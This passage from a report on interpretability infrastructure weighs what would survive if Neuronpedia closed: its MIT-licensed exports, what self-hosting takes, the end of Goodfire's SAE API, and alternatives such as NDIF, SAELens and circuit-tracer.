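| Weights of SAEs and transcoders | Mostly survive, for the same reason |
| Labels, examples and other page data | Survive if someone has copied the exports |
| Links in papers | Stop working unless someone keeps the web address running |
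| Saved attribution graphs | Disappear unless users have downloaded them |
| Saved searches and steering results | Probably disappear |
| Steering, text tests and new graphs | Stop until someone else runs the models |

Decode Research's donation page describes the code and data as MIT-licensed. The MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the material, provided they keep the licence notice. A new host would therefore not need permission to reopen the site from a copy, but it would need a new web address unless Decode Research handed over the old one.

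Most of the weights are on Hugging Face, including those of models that Neuronpedia's staff prepared. In June 2026, Neuronpedia's account there had 35 models, among them compressed versions of the natural language autoencoders for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Closing Neuronpedia would not by itself delete them.

#### How complete are the exports?

The licence allows anyone to copy the data, but the exports are in Neuronpedia's own cloud storage, so someone would have to copy them before Decode Research stopped paying for that storage. An independent archive could keep the data cheaply. At about two cents per gigabyte a month, storing five terabytes costs roughly $100 a month, which is as much as Lin's 2024 budget allowed for one day of servers.

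Accounts differ on what the exports contain. According to an undated page of Neuronpedia's documentation, full exports are available for only "some SAEs" and users must email to request the others, which would be impossible after a closure. But Lin wrote in March 2025 that the public datasets included all of the site's public data, and Neuronpedia repeated in November 2025 that exports of all its data were available. The documentation is probably out of date. Anyone planning to rely on the exports could check by rebuilding a few sources from them and comparing the results with the live pages.

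Even a complete export has limits. In March 2025 the datasets held more than 60 million features and 3 billion activations, or about 50 per feature. These are presumably the examples shown on each feature's page, since a full record would be much larger. They are enough to rebuild the page, but a researcher who wanted to see weaker activations or try other kinds of text would have to run the model again.

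#### Links, graphs and private work

A dead link to a feature would still be useful. A reader who had Bloom's weights could use the address gpt2-small/0-res-jb/7013 to find the feature's direction and recompute its top examples, but only if they could tell which file of weights the source name refers to. A paper can make that easier by citing the weights directly, including their version.

Attribution graphs are more fragile because their nodes and edges are in a separate file. Since November 2025, users have been able to download this file along with the labels. Without it, a reader would have to regenerate the graph, which requires the exact prompt, transcoders and settings. The result could still differ if the software had changed, as happened when circuit-tracer's developers fixed the bug in its error nodes.

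A user's saved searches and steering results are presumably not in the public exports, because other people can't browse them without a link. But the privacy policy allows Neuronpedia to export user-written labels for research. The terms of use offer no warranty, so users should keep their own copies of anything they need.

### What self-hosting takes

Anyone can already run a copy of Neuronpedia, either privately or for the public. The quickest way is a button that sets up the website on Vercel, a cloud hosting service, in a few clicks. Neuronpedia provides a demonstration database and inference servers for such copies to connect to, but these would presumably close along with the main site. A copy that could outlive Neuronpedia needs more work:

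1. Set up the website and its database.
2. Download the exports for the chosen sources and import them.
3. Run an inference server with the model and its SAEs, for text tests and steering.
4. Arrange access to a language model for new labels, and to an embedding model for label search.

These parts can run separately. Someone who only wants to read old pages can skip the last two steps. A university can connect its own inference system instead, as long as the system accepts the same requests. The site's current inference software, interp-engine, is also open source.

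The hardware needed to run a copy depends on how much of the site someone wants. A teacher could probably run one GPT-2 Small source on a laptop, since Lin once ran the public site's tests for that model without a graphics processor. A full copy requires an institution's resources because the larger models need data-centre processors. Downloading four terabytes at 100 megabits per second also takes almost four days, even before loading the data into a database.

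Lin said in 2025 that his team had tested all the set-up methods, but he listed data export and import as unfinished, along with guides to loading new SAEs. Self-hosting is therefore realistic for people used to running web services, but less so for the beginners who gain most from the public site.

### What happened to Goodfire's service

A similar service from Goodfire closed recently. In 2024 Goodfire trained SAEs on Llama 3.3 70B and let outside users work with them through an API (described in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*). Users could explore a map of the features, steer the model in a playground, or have AutoSteer choose the features. Goodfire believed Llama 3.3 70B was the most capable openly available model with such tools.

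In February 2026 Goodfire announced, in a notice added to the post, that it no longer supported the interface or the API. It gave no reason, but it may have had other priorities. A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* had named Anthropic among Goodfire's investors, and the company announced another funding round in the same month as the notice.

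The SAE itself remained available because Goodfire had put its weights on Hugging Face. Neuronpedia had added the SAE in November 2025, three months before the notice, with its own dashboards and labels, and added steering on 22 November. It still listed the SAE months after the notice, although it's less clear which live functions work. According to the November post, users could search with their own text, but Neuronpedia's release page, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE*, describes this search as not enabled.

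Open weights let a second organisation rebuild much of the first one's service without its help, but not all of it. AutoSteer was part of Goodfire's API, so anyone who wants to repeat the tests in *Mind the Coherence Gap* may have to write a replacement. Goodfire had also removed about 3.5% of the features from the hosted version because they were harmful or never active. People with the full weights can make such choices themselves instead of having a hosted service's operator make them for all its users.

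The rescue also depended on Neuronpedia, which is also a hosted service and has no obvious successor. One advantage it has over Goodfire's product is that its code and data are public, as well as the weights, so a successor could start from the existing pages instead of recomputing them.

### What could replace it?

No single alternative does everything that Neuronpedia does, but researchers could replace many of its functions separately.

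| Alternative | What it could replace | What would still be missing | Recent status |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnsight and NDIF | Running large open models remotely | Ready-made feature pages and labels | Began a collaboration with Neuronpedia in January 2026 |
| Transluce's neuron descriptions | Labels for the neurons of one Llama model | SAE features and most other models | Published in October 2024 |
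| SAELens | Running and training SAEs | Hosted pages and hardware | Featured in Neuronpedia's January 2026 update |
| circuit-tracer | Making and viewing attribution graphs | Shared links and hardware | Gained new functions in February 2026 |
| Companies' internal systems | Large studies by their own staff | Public access | Goodfire has used one on a trillion-parameter model |

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the closest substitute for Neuronpedia's live inference. Researchers use nnsight, a Python library, to specify which activations they want to read or change, and NDIF runs the model on its own hardware. NDIF is more flexible than the steering page, but researchers have to write code and supply their own SAE. The two projects also work together, as Neuronpedia announced in January 2026.

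Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, put the cost at about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the model. For each neuron, a language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions, and a second model chose the one that best predicted the neuron's activations on new text. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people, but the comparison favours the automatic ones because the researchers used this kind of score to select them. Someone studying this model's neurons could use these descriptions without Neuronpedia, but they wouldn't help with Gemma, Qwen or any SAE.

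Researchers can do much of what the site does on their own computers with SAELens and circuit-tracer. Copies already installed would keep working if Neuronpedia closed, and the weights they use would remain on Hugging Face. Working locally takes hardware and time, since users have to find the top examples and generate the labels themselves, or import the old ones.

AI companies would lose the least if Neuronpedia closed. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company modified SGLang, a program for running language models quickly, to record activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. The modified system could process 3 billion tokens in about six hours on ten machines with eight graphics processors each. The activations from just one layer took up 33 terabytes, more than six times the size Neuronpedia advertises for its whole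 collection. Outsiders can't use this system, so it wouldn't help a student with only a laptop.

The public alternatives also depend partly on Decode Research, which maintains SAELens and publishes new versions of circuit-tracer. If the organisation closed along with the website, both programs would need new maintainers. TransformerLens, another widely used interpretability library, has also had money problems, and Nanda gave it $13,000 in "bridge funding". Old software can keep running for years without such support, but new models often require code changes that someone must find time to write.
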